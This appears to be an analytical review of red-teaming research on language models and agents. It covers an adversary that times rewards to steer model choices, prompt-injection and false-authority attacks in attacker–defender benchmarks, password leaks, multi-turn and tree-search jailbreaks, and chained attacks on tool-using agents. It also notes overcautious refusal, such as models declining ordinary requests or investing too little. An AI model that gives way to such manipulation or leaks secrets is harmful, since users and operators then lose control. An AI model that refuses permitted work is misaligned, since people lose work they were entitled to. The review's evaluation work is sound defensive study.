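The adversary is a second program, which learns by playing against this predictor. Before each trial, it sets whether Planet X and Planet Y would each give a reward if chosen, and it scores a point whenever the predictor chooses X, the target. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each planet over the game, since otherwise it could reward X every time and never Y. The predictor takes little compute to run, so the adversary can train on far more games than anyone could play with a person or a commercial model.

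Finally, the trained adversary sets the rewards for the real model. The predictor no longer makes choices and only follows the real model's play. The adversary uses the predictor's internal summary to estimate what the model will do next.

The predictor was trained only on games with random rewards, so its forecasts may fail on the unusual sequences an adversary creates. In the human experiment, the adversary got the predictor to choose the target on 76.4 percent of trials and got people to choose it on 70 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues think part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of participants.

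### Steering the choice of planet

The adversary greatly increased the choice of Planet X in all four models.

| Model | Chose the target with random rewards | Chose the target with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 usually settled on one planet and stayed there, choosing X in some games and Y in others. Their starting figures are averages over both kinds of game. To steer these models, the adversary mostly needed to influence which planet they settled on.

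The adversary did this by exploiting the fact that a player sees only the result for the planet it visits. At the start of the game, the adversary placed many rewards on X, until the model preferred it. After that, occasional rewards were enough to keep the model there. The adversary used up Y's rewards on trials when the model was unlikely to visit Y. If the predictor gives a 95 percent chance of X, a reward on Y has only a 5 percent chance of being found. If all 25 of Y's rewards were placed on such trials, the model would find one or two on average, compared with 12 or 13 on trials with even odds. When the model visited Y, the adversary put more rewards on X until the model returned.

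Against people, the adversary also learned to exploit a habit. Some simulated players tended to return to X after an unrewarded visit to Y, so the adversary placed a reward on Y right after each such visit, when the player was about to switch back. *Attractor Inversion*, which fits very small networks to human play, finds that adversarial rewards in the bandit game significantly shift only the states the network settles into when no reward arrives. This is consistent with the tactic of keeping a player through long stretches without a reward.

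GPT-3.5 resisted best because it kept trying the other planet after several unrewarded choices. When the adversary ran short of rewards for X, GPT-3.5 began to switch. The other three models rarely switched once they had a preference.

Because the totals are equal, an audit that only counts them would miss the manipulation. For example, an online marketplace could steer a purchasing agent towards one of two suppliers by choosing when to offer discounts, even if every discount is real and both suppliers get the same number each month.

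Before the attack, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 earned about as many rewards as people did, yet they were the easiest to steer. This is not very surprising, because the score contains almost no information about how a model chooses. When both planets give a reward at random a quarter of the time, every way of choosing earns 25 rewards per 100 trials on average.

Switching rates are more informative. After a trial without a reward, people changed planets about 40 percentage points more often than GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 or DeepSeek-V3. The gap between people and GPT-3.5 was only 10 to 17 points. GPT-3.5 switched the most of the four models and was also the hardest to steer, though four models are too few to establish a rule.

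The adversary doesn't reduce the model's total reward, either. A model that always chose X would collect all 25 of X's rewards, the same number a player choosing at random would get on average. The experiment measures control over a choice, and whether that control is harmful depends on what the choice represents.

It is also unclear how much the adaptive adversary contributed. The table compares it with random rewards, but a fixed schedule with most of X's rewards at the start might work nearly as well on models that settle so early. Hand-made methods can compete when the players are people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a simple algorithm, based on people's liking for regular patterns, that beat every rival in a competition to steer choices.

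An adversary trained on one kind of player may do badly against another. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and Q-learning players chose its target on 73.4 percent of trials. Against the adversary trained on human play, they chose the target on only 55.2 percent. The adversary trained on Q-learning got the network that imitated people to choose the target on 58.1 percent of trials. A tester should therefore train a new adversary for each model, and probably again after a major update. A real attacker would need to do the same, but it is not hard to collect 200 games of 100 choices from a public model.

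### Newer models in the same game

Three of the same researchers, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), later tested newer models on the bandit game in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*. They ran 200 games in each condition with each of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. These models still had the habit that the earlier adversary exploited. The study didn't include an adversary, so it can't show how far anyone could steer them.

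When both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time, the models almost always visited X first. In 90 to 97 percent of games at the least random setting, they chose the same planet on at least 80 percent of trials. After a visit without a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched only 3 percent of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9 percent of the time. More random settings increased switching, but the models still tended to commit to one planet early.

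Rarely checking the alternative can look like competence. In another condition, one planet gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. At the least random setting, the models chose the better planet on 95 to 98 percent of trials. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 earned 73 and 74 rewards, close to the average of 75 that always choosing the better planet would earn. A developer who tested only this condition would see little reason to worry about the habit.

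Wang and colleagues explain the behaviour with a standard model of learning. The player keeps an estimated value *V* for each planet and updates it after each visit:

new *V* = old *V* + *A* × (*r* − old *V*)

Here *r* is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, and *A* is the learning rate. The player then chooses Planet Y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*τ*(*V*Y − *V*X)))

A high *τ* means the player nearly always picks the planet with the higher value, even when the difference is small. With equal payoffs, the fitted learning rates were low (0.09 to 0.22), and *τ* was almost exactly 5, the highest value the researchers allowed. They conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically.

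The cap on *τ* makes this explanation less certain. A player who has settled on X will value it at about 0.25, its true payout rate, and may still value Y at zero. With *τ* at 5, the formula gives that player a 78 percent chance of choosing X again. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 repeated their choice about 97 percent of the time even after a miss, so they were more rigid than the fitted model allows. Another factor, such as a tendency to repeat the last answer, may contribute. Wang and colleagues suggest adding repetition to the model in future work.

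The experiment also limited every answer to a single token, which left no room for written reasoning. *TextBandit* (2025) found similar early commitment in small open models, again with reasoning suppressed. Qwen3-4B chose the best option 89.2 percent of the time, but the larger Qwen3-8B did so only 37.5 percent of the time. A model that reasons before each choice might explore more, but neither study tested this.

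An attacker who can't control rewards may still control how the options appear. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* reports on a game in which researchers marked an option as the default, suggested it or highlighted it. Players had to spend points to uncover information about hidden prizes, so following the hint saved effort. For many products, this attack is more realistic than the bandit game because a seller can usually change its own listing more easily than the results a buyer sees.

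### Exploitation in a game of trust

Zhang and colleagues also used a trust game in which the model is an investor and the adversary is its partner, the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and decides how much to send. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of it. If the investor sends *I* and the trustee returns a fraction *q* of the tripled sum, they earn

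investor: 20 − *I* + 3*qI*

trustee: 3*I*(1 − *q*)

The investor gains from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives. Together they earn 20 + 2*I* units per round. If the investor never sends anything, it finishes with 200 units and the trustee with none. If it sends everything in every round, they have 600 units to divide.

The researchers trained two adversaries for each model, one to maximise its own earnings and the other to make the final earnings equal. Against people, Dezfouli and colleagues' selfish adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once it had built trust, and returned nothing in the last round.

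GPT-3.5, the hardest model to steer in the bandit game, did worst here. Its selfish adversary earned 377 units, compared with 273 for the adversary that played against people. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 sent so little that their adversaries finished with less than they did. Gemini 1.5 also finished slightly ahead, with 224 units to its adversary's 205. From those totals, it must have sent about 11 units per round on average, which earned it only 24 units more than keeping everything would have.

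Zhang and colleagues link GPT-3.5's losses to its willingness to explore, which they also credit for its resistance in the bandit game. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 responded to bad results in the bandit game, where it switched planets after several misses, but responded too little in the other game, where it kept sending money after poor repayments.

Caution protected GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, but it lowered both sides' earnings when the adversary aimed for a fair result. The two models gradually invested less even when the repayments were moderate, whereas people cooperated with the fair adversary and both sides earned well. A test that counted only the adversary's winnings would give a perfect score to a model that never invested. Playing against a fair adversary shows how much a model's caution reduces earnings, much as harmless requests show whether a chatbot refuses too much.

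### Tournaments between models

Squid Game, a benchmark named after the television series, covers more models and more kinds of task. In *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial*, Chen, Zhang and Zhai (2026) entered 52 models in 20 knockout tournaments of six levels each. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, as well as much older ones.

| Level | What the models do | Average number entering | Share surviving |
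|---|---|---|---|
| Red-Green Light | Work on a long task and stop correctly when interrupted | 52 | 35.1% |
| Sugar Honeycombs | Simplify bad code without breaking it | 18.25 | 65.8% |
| Tug of War | Debate in teams of three | 12.05 | 80.2% |
| Marbles | Set quiz questions to defeat an opponent | 9.67 | 91.3% |
| Glass Stepping Stones | Infer a safe path from earlier players' mistakes | 8.83 | 41.8% |
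| The Final | Attack another model's safety rules and defend their own | 3.69 | 27.1% |

Manipulation matters mainly in the debate and the final. In the debate, each team receives a position on a topic from the 2025 World Universities Debating Championship and a budget of 10,000 characters. At the end, the team states its final view, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and five human raters judge whether it upholds, weakens or contradicts the original position. The raters and the model agreed on about 94 to 97 percent of 2,863 judgements. This is reassuring because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a contestant and survived every debate it entered.

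Chen and colleagues treat a shift in a team's position as a security flaw. But the models were defending positions assigned to them in the game, so a shift doesn't show that their own opinions changed. Conceding to a better argument can also be good judgement. To count a shift as manipulation, a tester would need to know that the opposing case was false or misleading. They could ensure this by using topics with a known answer and giving one side fabricated evidence.

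The debate's survival rate is also a poor measure of how easily a model gives way, because a model's teammates change between tournaments and a team can lose by running out of characters. In smaller tournaments with the levels in a different order, survival in the debate ranged from 48 to 72 percent, compared with 80 percent in the main experiment. When the debate came first, the format eliminated exactly half the field.

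The final is closer to a safety test. It uses 100 questions from SALAD-Bench, a published collection of safety tests, and each question has a list of safe and harmful answers. The defender chooses an answer, the attacker spends up to 20 turns trying to change that choice, and the defender then chooses again. The attack succeeds if the defender moves from a safe answer to a harmful one. The two models also swap roles, and the one that succeeds more often, in attack or defence, wins.

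The 27.1 percent survival rate in the final follows from the rules and does not measure the models' safety. An average of 3.69 models reached the final and one had to win, so the rate was 1 divided by 3.69, or 27.1 percent. It would be the same if every finalist were ten times harder to manipulate. Winning is also weak evidence of a model's defences, because a model may win through skill in attack.

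Only 15 of the 52 models ever reached the final, according to the pass rates for each model, so most never took this test. Claude Opus 4.1 failed the first level in all 20 tournaments. That level required models to respond to an interruption with a code whose digits added up to a given sum, so Claude's zero in the final reflects trouble with the interruption task, not weak safety training.

The published figures for the final are also hard to reconcile. Twenty tournaments with an average of 3.69 finalists and one winner each should have produced about 74 places in the final and 20 wins. Multiplying each model's appearances at the fifth level by its pass rate there gives only 48 places, and the pass rates for the final then give 7 wins, shared by four models. Some tournaments may have ended before a final, since 48 places over 13 tournaments also averages 3.69, but 6 of the 13 expected wins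 would still be missing. The ranking of the finalists therefore depends on very few matches, and possibly on an incomplete record.

A more useful result would be the share of defences in which each model moved from a safe answer to a harmful one. Every model would need to face the same attackers and questions, including models that could not simplify code or cross the glass bridge.

Chen and colleagues also compared their results with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes on their answers. The correlation between models' combined pass rates and their Arena scores was only 0.3675, which accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in scores. The two benchmarks are therefore not interchangeable, and Chen and colleagues suggest that performance in dynamic and static tests may be largely separate abilities.

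The low correlation with Chatbot Arena doesn't show that Squid Game measures a distinct ability to resist manipulation. The combined score mixes coding, arithmetic, quiz questions and luck in the draw, and a model that fails early scores zero on everything after that. Noise alone would lower the correlation with any other test. A good first check would be to compare the rankings from two separate halves of the 20 tournaments. If those also disagreed, noise would be enough to explain the low correlation.

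### From steered choices to harmful content

A model could choose Planet X, as an adversary intends, on 95 percent of trials and still refuse every request for dangerous instructions. Choosing either planet doesn't conflict with the model's safety training, whereas an attacker seeking harmful content has to overcome that training. Both kinds of attack work through the text in the model's context, but that isn't evidence that a model weak against one will be weak against the other. Zhang's experiments didn't include requests for harmful content. GPT-3.5 fared differently in the two games, so even similar tests can't be assumed to give similar results.

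The final of Squid Game comes closer, because the defender has safety rules and the attacker tries to make it break them. But the defender picks from a list that already contains the harmful answers. In the published example, the question is how to check that a site on the dark web is secure, and the two harmful answers falsely claim that there is no danger. A model that picks one of them has endorsed bad advice, but it hasn't written anything the attacker didn't already have. Some models might choose a harmful option from a list but refuse to write harmful instructions in full, and others might do the reverse, so a tester needs to measure the two separately.

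For some products, though, the model's choice itself causes the harm. If a model approves payments, ranks job applicants or selects suppliers, software may act on its answer without anyone reading it. In the vendor-rating scenario from Jain and colleagues' benchmark, a manipulated score could send a contract to the wrong company, and a test that only counts refusals would miss it.

Someone testing a purchasing agent could adapt the bandit experiment. They would record the agent's choices under ordinary conditions, identify which results or listings a seller could influence, and let an adversary control only those. The test should include a simple fixed schedule, to show whether the adversary needs to adapt, and some honest sellers, to show whether an agent that resists manipulation also turns down good offers. The experiment would be of very little use for a chatbot that cannot take actions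 and whose main risk is writing dangerous instructions.

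## Testing a model against an attacker that learns from its replies

The adversary in the bandit game could only decide when to reward each planet. An attacker that writes text has much more freedom, so the tester has more to decide before starting: which outcome counts as a failure, what the attacker controls and sees, which side remembers earlier attempts, how many attempts to allow, how to check for success, and which harmless tasks the model must still complete.

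For example, Jain and colleagues varied several of these choices separately in their benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, which makes nine pairings. Each pairing fought five battles in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945. Depending on the defender, attackers had won 0 to 1 percent of battles after one round and 7.9 to 16.8 percent after fifteen. A conference abstract gives final rates of 8.3 to 19.0 percent, which the revised paper replaces with the rates above.

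### The task and the forbidden outcome

A tester can start from the worst thing the product could plausibly do. For an agent that rates suppliers, this might be giving an unsafe supplier a high score. Alternatively, the tester can use a published collection of harmful requests, which makes it easier to compare models. But even if the supplier-rating agent refused every request in such a collection, its ratings might still be untested.

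Eleven of the 21 scenarios involve instructions or false claims planted in material the defender processes, and six involve leaks of private data. The other four cover insecure output, unapproved software packages and the extraction of hidden instructions. Each scenario has a fixed rule for what counts as a failure, so two testers judging the same reply should agree.

A precise rule can still count a loss when the defender's reply may do little harm. In one scenario, the defender drafts replies to support tickets and loses if a certain referral code appears in any of them, even in a reply to the attacker's own ticket, which no other customer would see. That scenario produced 30 of the 108 attacker wins in the main evaluation. In another, the defender loses if an account number appears in a list of tasks, even if the task is to investigate a suspicious transfer.

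The researchers also revised scenarios after trial runs, aiming for tasks that attackers would win 30 to 70 percent of the time when the same model played both sides. This avoids wasting battles on tasks that every model passes or every model fails. But the overall attack success rate then depends on which scenarios the researchers kept, so it can't be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use.

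### What the attacker controls and sees

In most of the scenarios, the attacker controls one piece of text, such as a vendor's email or a questionnaire answer, inside a larger prompt that it can't otherwise change. After each round, it sees the defender's whole reply and the feedback from the checking program. Real attackers often see less. For example, a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV may only find out whether they got an interview. Full feedback suits a test meant to find as many weaknesses as possible, while restricted feedback gives a better estimate of the risk to a particular product.

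The measured success rate depends heavily on the choice of attacker. Opus 4.6 won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. If GPT-5.4 had been the only attacker, the attack success rate would have been below 7 percent against every defender. Some of these differences may come from the attacking models' own refusals.

Using several attackers is a sensible precaution, though its benefit is hard to measure. Jain and colleagues report that the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but in three times as many battles. Since the combined count is the sum of the three separate counts, the best attacker might have found just as many if it had run for three times as long.

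If an attacker fails in a few battles, that is only weak evidence that it can't succeed. In a scenario where the defender runs a shop in a game, the Opus attacker won none of its five battles against Gemini, but it won 10 of 15 in a later experiment.

Human testers can try methods that a model would refuse to use, but they cost more and are harder to keep consistent across targets. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences. It helped analyse one hosted by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to hijack 13 frontier models. For a high-stakes product, a tester could use model attackers for broad coverage and people to test for the most serious outcomes.

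### Whether each side remembers

With 15 attempts per battle, an attacker that could see its earlier inputs and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 battles, while one that couldn't see this history won none. Part of the advantage could come from avoiding repetition, since an attacker that can't see its earlier inputs may write almost the same thing 15 times. Testing a third group of attackers that saw their own inputs but no replies would help separate the effect of learning about the defender from the effect of trying something new.

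The benefit of history also depended on the attacker. With history, Opus 4.6 won 11 of 18 battles and GPT-5.4 won 2. Two of the Opus wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none would still be a large difference.

In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues varied the defender's memory. They used an Opus attacker in three scenarios and gave it the same instructions throughout. The attacker won 31 of 54 battles (57.4 percent) when the defender started a fresh session each round, and 17 of 54 (31.5 percent) when the defender could see the earlier exchanges.

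Nearly all of this improvement came from one scenario, in which the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes. There, attacker wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1. They fell only from 13 to 11 when the defender had to keep a password secret, and stayed at 5 when it had to judge a research paper. Memory may help a defender notice repeated attempts to plant the same kind of content, but it doesn't seem to help against every kind of attack.

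The attacker's instructions in this comparison were written for a defender without memory. The researchers also tried instructions written for a defender with memory, and the attacker won only 8 of 54 battles. Knowing the true situation should not make an attacker weaker, so the second set of instructions may have been worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well memory protects a model against an attacker skilled at long conversations.

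If a product keeps a history that users can't erase, a test with fresh sessions may overstate the risk. The test should keep that history, and the attacker should know that the defending model has access to it. Many products keep a history but also let users start a new chat, so they need testing both with fresh sessions and with the saved history.

### How many attempts to allow

A small budget is cheap and shows what a casual attacker might achieve. A larger one gives a determined attacker time to learn. Jain and colleagues scored the same battles at several cut-off points:

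| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A tester who stopped after one round would have seen almost no risk in any of the three models. Success was still rising when the battles ended after 15 rounds, with 23 of the 108 wins coming in the last five, so the final rates are not upper limits.

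These figures alone don't show whether the rise comes from learning. Attackers won 3 of 945 battles in the first round. If all 15 rounds had been independent attempts with that success rate, attackers would have been expected to win about 4.7 percent of battles by the end. They won 11.4 percent, which suggests that later attempts were better. But three wins are too few to measure the first-round rate accurately. The true rate could have been 0.9 percent, in which case 15 independent attempts would succeed about 13 percent of the time. The experiment that removed the attacker's history is much better evidence of learning.

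Many jailbreak researchers use a different kind of repetition, in which the attacker builds up to a harmful request over several turns of one conversation. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used 159 harmful requests to test how much of the reported success of five such methods depends on the test conditions. They first gave each method the budget from its original paper, with up to 50 exchanges. Then they limited every method to 10 exchanges, with no restarts after a failure.

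Against GPT-5, one method's success rate fell from 81.1 to 45.9 percent, while another's stayed at about 24 or 25 percent. The ranking also changed when the researchers used the smaller budget and required three judges to agree, and against GPT-4o a method that had ranked fourth of the five came first. Larger budgets and more lenient judging therefore accounted for some of the apparent progress in these attacks.

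Learning from the model's replies still seems to help, and so does persistence. The two methods that did best under equal conditions wrote each message after reading the model's last reply, whereas the other three planned their messages in advance. When Zhang, Wei and colleagues replaced only the part that writes the messages, the success rate fell considerably. But they also found that repeating one strategy with some randomness eventually worked about as well as going through a list of different strategies.

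That study compared multi-turn methods only with each other, so it can't show whether a conversation works better than a single message. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations work better and that success increases with the number of turns. However, a separate system wrote the single messages, so the difference may partly reflect how well each system writes attacks. A conversation also gives the attacker several replies instead of one.

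Older evidence is mixed. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found clear differences between single-turn and multi-turn attacks, but which kind worked better depended on the model. It ran each prompt only once, so chance may have affected the size of these differences. *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents, cites *One-shot is Enough* (Ha and colleagues, 2025), which condensed multi-turn attacks into single prompts.

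A fairer comparison would give the same attacker the same total number of messages to use either in one conversation or across separate sessions. Until researchers have run this comparison on current models, testers have good reason to include both kinds of attack, but not to assume that longer conversations are always more dangerous.

Testers can also measure a budget in time. The UK's AI Security Institute records how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way past a system's safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that safeguards are improving, but that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. A pass-or-fail result would not show that improvement, because every system would fail.

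### Replaying attacks that worked

Live attacks are expensive and vary from run to run. A tester can save the successful ones and replay them as a static attack set. To measure what is lost when the attacks no longer adapt to a model's replies, Jain and colleagues replayed each input sequence from 62 successful battles three times against each of the three models.

The attacks had all succeeded before, and they worked again on the same model in 125 of 186 trials (67.2 percent), so a single result depends partly on chance. A developer who replays an attack once after an update and sees it fail can't conclude that the update fixed the weakness.

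On the other two models, the attacks worked in only 44 of 372 trials, or 11.8 percent. Attacks discovered against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those discovered against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

This shows how a fixed list of attacks can mislead. Attacks discovered against the other two models succeeded against Opus 4.6 in only 4 of 150 trials, while attacks discovered against Opus itself succeeded in 16 of 36. Replaying known attacks is an easy way to check for old weaknesses after an update, but testing a new model requires attacks designed for it.

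### The success check and harmless tasks

A program can quickly and consistently check for a secret code or a score above 70. Programs are less reliable at detecting harmful advice, which a model can express in many ways, so testers usually rely on another model or a person to judge it, though either can be wrong.

Even when a simple program decides whether the attacker has won, the result depends on how the program is written. Some of the checks by Jain and colleagues ignored protected text within a refusal, because the researchers assumed that a model that refused hadn't leaked anything. When they searched the whole output, attacker wins rose from 108 to 152 of 945. In a scenario about a confidential vendor assessment, wins rose from none to 24 of 45. In some of the extra cases, the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule but reveals nothing new. Others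 were real leaks. Saving full transcripts lets a tester correct such mistakes without running the battles again.

A defender that refuses everything would pass every check described so far, so the test also needs harmless tasks, preferably ones that look like the attacks. For example, an agent that must reject a forged change to a reviewer's score should also have to accept a genuine correction.

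The researchers measured both security and helpfulness in an open competition. Teams wrote harnesses to help the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, attack or defend. Excluding two teams whose software often failed, attackers won between 8.5 and 32.2 percent of battles, depending on the defending harness. The median team passed 96.6 percent of harmless tasks on the first attempt.

The team with the 8.5 percent attack rate passed 97.8 percent of its harmless tasks. Another team passed only 70.8 percent at the first attempt, yet attackers beat it in 18.3 percent of battles. Across all teams, security and helpfulness were almost unrelated. The comparison is rough because the harmless tasks came from different scenarios and may have involved earlier versions of the harnesses, but it suggests that software around the model can improve security without making the model much less useful.

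Testers also need a rule for technical failures. The competition recorded 838 battles as attacker wins when the defender's software crashed, timed out or returned an error. Excluding these battles reduced the gap between the best and worst defending harnesses from 44.7 percentage points to 26.5. A crash may be a serious problem for a product, but it isn't evidence that an attacker manipulated the model, so it belongs in a separate category.

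### Opposite weaknesses behind similar totals

Opus 4.6 lost 25 of its 315 battles as the defender and GPT-5.4 lost 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Opus, GPT and Gemini had quite different weaknesses. Jain and colleagues noticed these differences in the main evaluation, where each defender fought only 15 battles per scenario, and then ran larger tests on the scenarios with the biggest gaps.

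In one, the defender is a coding assistant that must not reveal a password left in its context by an earlier user. In the other, the defender decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker falsely claims authority to change the reviewers' scores. The table shows how many times out of 60 the attacker won in two later evaluations.

| Scenario | Attackers | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
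|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | All three models | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Keeping a password secret | Opus 4.6 only | 38 | 14 | 12 |
| Rejecting false authority | All three models | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| Rejecting false authority | Opus 4.6 only | 0 | 1 | 47 |

The pattern held in both evaluations, so the researchers probably didn't just pick out lucky results. In one battle, Opus wrote that it couldn't share another user's credentials, then included the password in a technical explanation. It seems to have recognised the rule but not applied it to everything it wrote. Gemini kept the password secret in most battles but often accepted the forged scores.

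A company choosing a model for an assistant that handles passwords would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one choosing a model to assess documents. Neither company could learn this from the overall rates, which also depend on how many scenarios of each kind the benchmark contains.

The same difference appeared when the researchers tried a simple defence. They added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, under which it was to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material and rely on the earlier or main part. An Opus attacker was then tested against the three defenders in six scenarios. It won 110 of 270 battles (40.7 percent) without the added paragraph and 70 of 270 (25.9 percent) with it.

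| Scenario | Wins without the paragraph, out of 45 | Wins with it, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| False authority over a paper | 13 | 0 |
| False authority over a game shop | 10 | 0 |
| Vendor rating | 6 | 1 |
| Meeting notes | 30 | 23 |
| Code approval | 33 | 28 |
| Keeping a password secret | 18 | 18 |

The paragraph eliminated attacker wins in the two false-authority scenarios, where only Gemini had lost. The smaller changes in the other scenarios could be due to chance, and the password scenario didn't change at all. Overall, attacker wins fell by 40, and Gemini accounted for 31 of that drop. The paragraph corrects a particular mistake, so a model that doesn't make that mistake gains little from it.

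The rule could also cause errors, because later additions are sometimes genuine corrections. In a small trial with harmless tasks, a judge rated 22 of 30 responses helpful without the rule and 23 of 30 with it. The trial can't rule out such errors, because it covered only ten topics and the saved records omit the questions. Anyone who adopts a rule like this should test it on documents with genuine corrections and against attackers who know about it.

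### Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested newer models on a much larger set of requests. The first version covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a revised version added Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads a security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, describes the work as independent of Anthropic, but the report has no funding statement. The tests used HackAgent, the laboratory's own tool, so the laboratory has some interest in showing that the tool finds weaknesses.

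The researchers used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. They generated the attacks with an openly available model that had been modified so that it wouldn't refuse. They compared fixed disguises, which apply the same transformation to any request, with single-message persuasion and a tree search that keeps developing its most promising attempts. They also tested a simpler method of repeated rewriting, but didn't complete those tests for all the models.

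| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Single persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single persuasive message, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

Fixed disguises almost never worked, and tree search did much better. The reported success rates exaggerate the gap, however, because the study counted each of the six fixed disguises tried on a request as a separate attempt, but counted a whole tree search, which may involve many messages, as one. Against Opus 4.8, the fixed disguises succeeded 80 times, so they worked on at most 80 of 7,826 requests, or 1.0 percent. Tree search worked on 8.5 percent, which is at least eight times the rate.

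Some of that advantage didn't come from learning. About half of the successful tree searches against the two Fable models succeeded at the first step, when the attacker had little feedback. These counts are approximate, because they don't match the final totals in the same report. But they suggest that an attack written for a particular request can work much better than a standard disguise, even before the attacker adapts.

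Fable 5 looked more robust than Opus 4.8 partly because it answered less often. Across the persuasion and tree-search attacks, Opus returned some text in 91.0 percent of attempts and Fable 5 in 56.1 percent. When Franco counted only attempts that received an answer, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate against both models (10.13 and 9.74 percent), but Fable 5 remained much more resistant to persuasion.

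An attack that gets no answer has failed, so the rate for all attempts better measures what an attacker can obtain. The rate for answered attempts is less reliable because Fable 5 may have declined the requests it would have handled worst. An empty reply could also come from a filter outside the model or a technical fault. Above all, the study didn't include harmless tasks, so we can't tell whether Fable 5 was recognising attacks or also declining many ordinary requests.

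The judging was stricter than in many studies. A first scorer flagged possible successes, and at least four of five models from different companies had to confirm each one. The panel did not review any successful attacks that the first scorer missed, and no one has checked a large sample by hand. Fable 5 had the lowest rate of confirmed successes regardless of how many judges had to agree, but the order of the other two models changed with that threshold.

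Fable 5.1 appears to be much easier to persuade than Fable 5, although the laboratory tested them with different attacking models. The report argues that the change of attacker can't explain the whole difference, partly because the gap disappears for answered tree searches. But its results for those searches still differ, at 9.74 and 12.07 percent. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question. A company that upgrades should repeat its tests and not assume that the newer model is safer.

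### When the environment also changes

The defenders in both of these studies only produced text. AgentDojo (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for agents whose actions change what they or the attacker can do next. It combines tool-using agents, ordinary tasks, planted instructions and defences, so a tester can see whether an agent resists an attack and still completes its task.

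A test environment can change without the attacker adapting to the model. CAISI extended AgentDojo to test agent hijacking and concluded that evaluators need attacks optimised for each system. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust against attacks from earlier tests, but real attackers would look for new weaknesses in it.

DREAM, the benchmark by Lu and colleagues, lets the attacker adapt across environments. It has a library of 1,986 single attack steps covering 349 simulated environments, such as company databases and medical systems. An attacking model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chooses a step and sends it to the agent. Another component saves anything useful in the reply, such as a customer's ID number, for later steps in other environments. If a step fails, the attacker can go back and try a different path.

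The researchers tested 12 models, with 100 attack chains for each. The attacker's success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 24 percent, and highest against Qwen3-235B, at 83 percent. The paper's summary says that over 68 percent of long attack chains succeeded. But the success rate counts individual steps, including those on paths the attacker abandoned, and its average across the 12 models is 67.5 percent. A successful step may reveal only a harmless detail, so the rate doesn't show how often an attacker achieved a serious goal.

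Lu and colleagues also report that attacks became far more severe as the chains grew longer, with average scores rising from about 1.5 for one step to over 10 for five. This is partly because of how they calculated severity. They added up the scores for the steps in each chain, counting later steps somewhat less, so five equally severe steps could score up to five times as much as one. They compared the increase with a baseline that grows by 19 percent per step, which reaches only 2.4 times its starting level after five steps.

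The paper's grouping of the chains exaggerates the effect further. If a planned five-step attack failed, the paper classified it by the length of the longest part that had succeeded. The five-step group therefore contains only attacks that went well, while the one-step group includes many that failed early. Longer chains may still be more dangerous, and the paper describes one in which information from a routine query later helped the attacker delete a patient's genetic data. To measure the added danger, a tester would need to compare attackers that have the same goal and total number of steps but differ in whether they can carry information from one environment to another.

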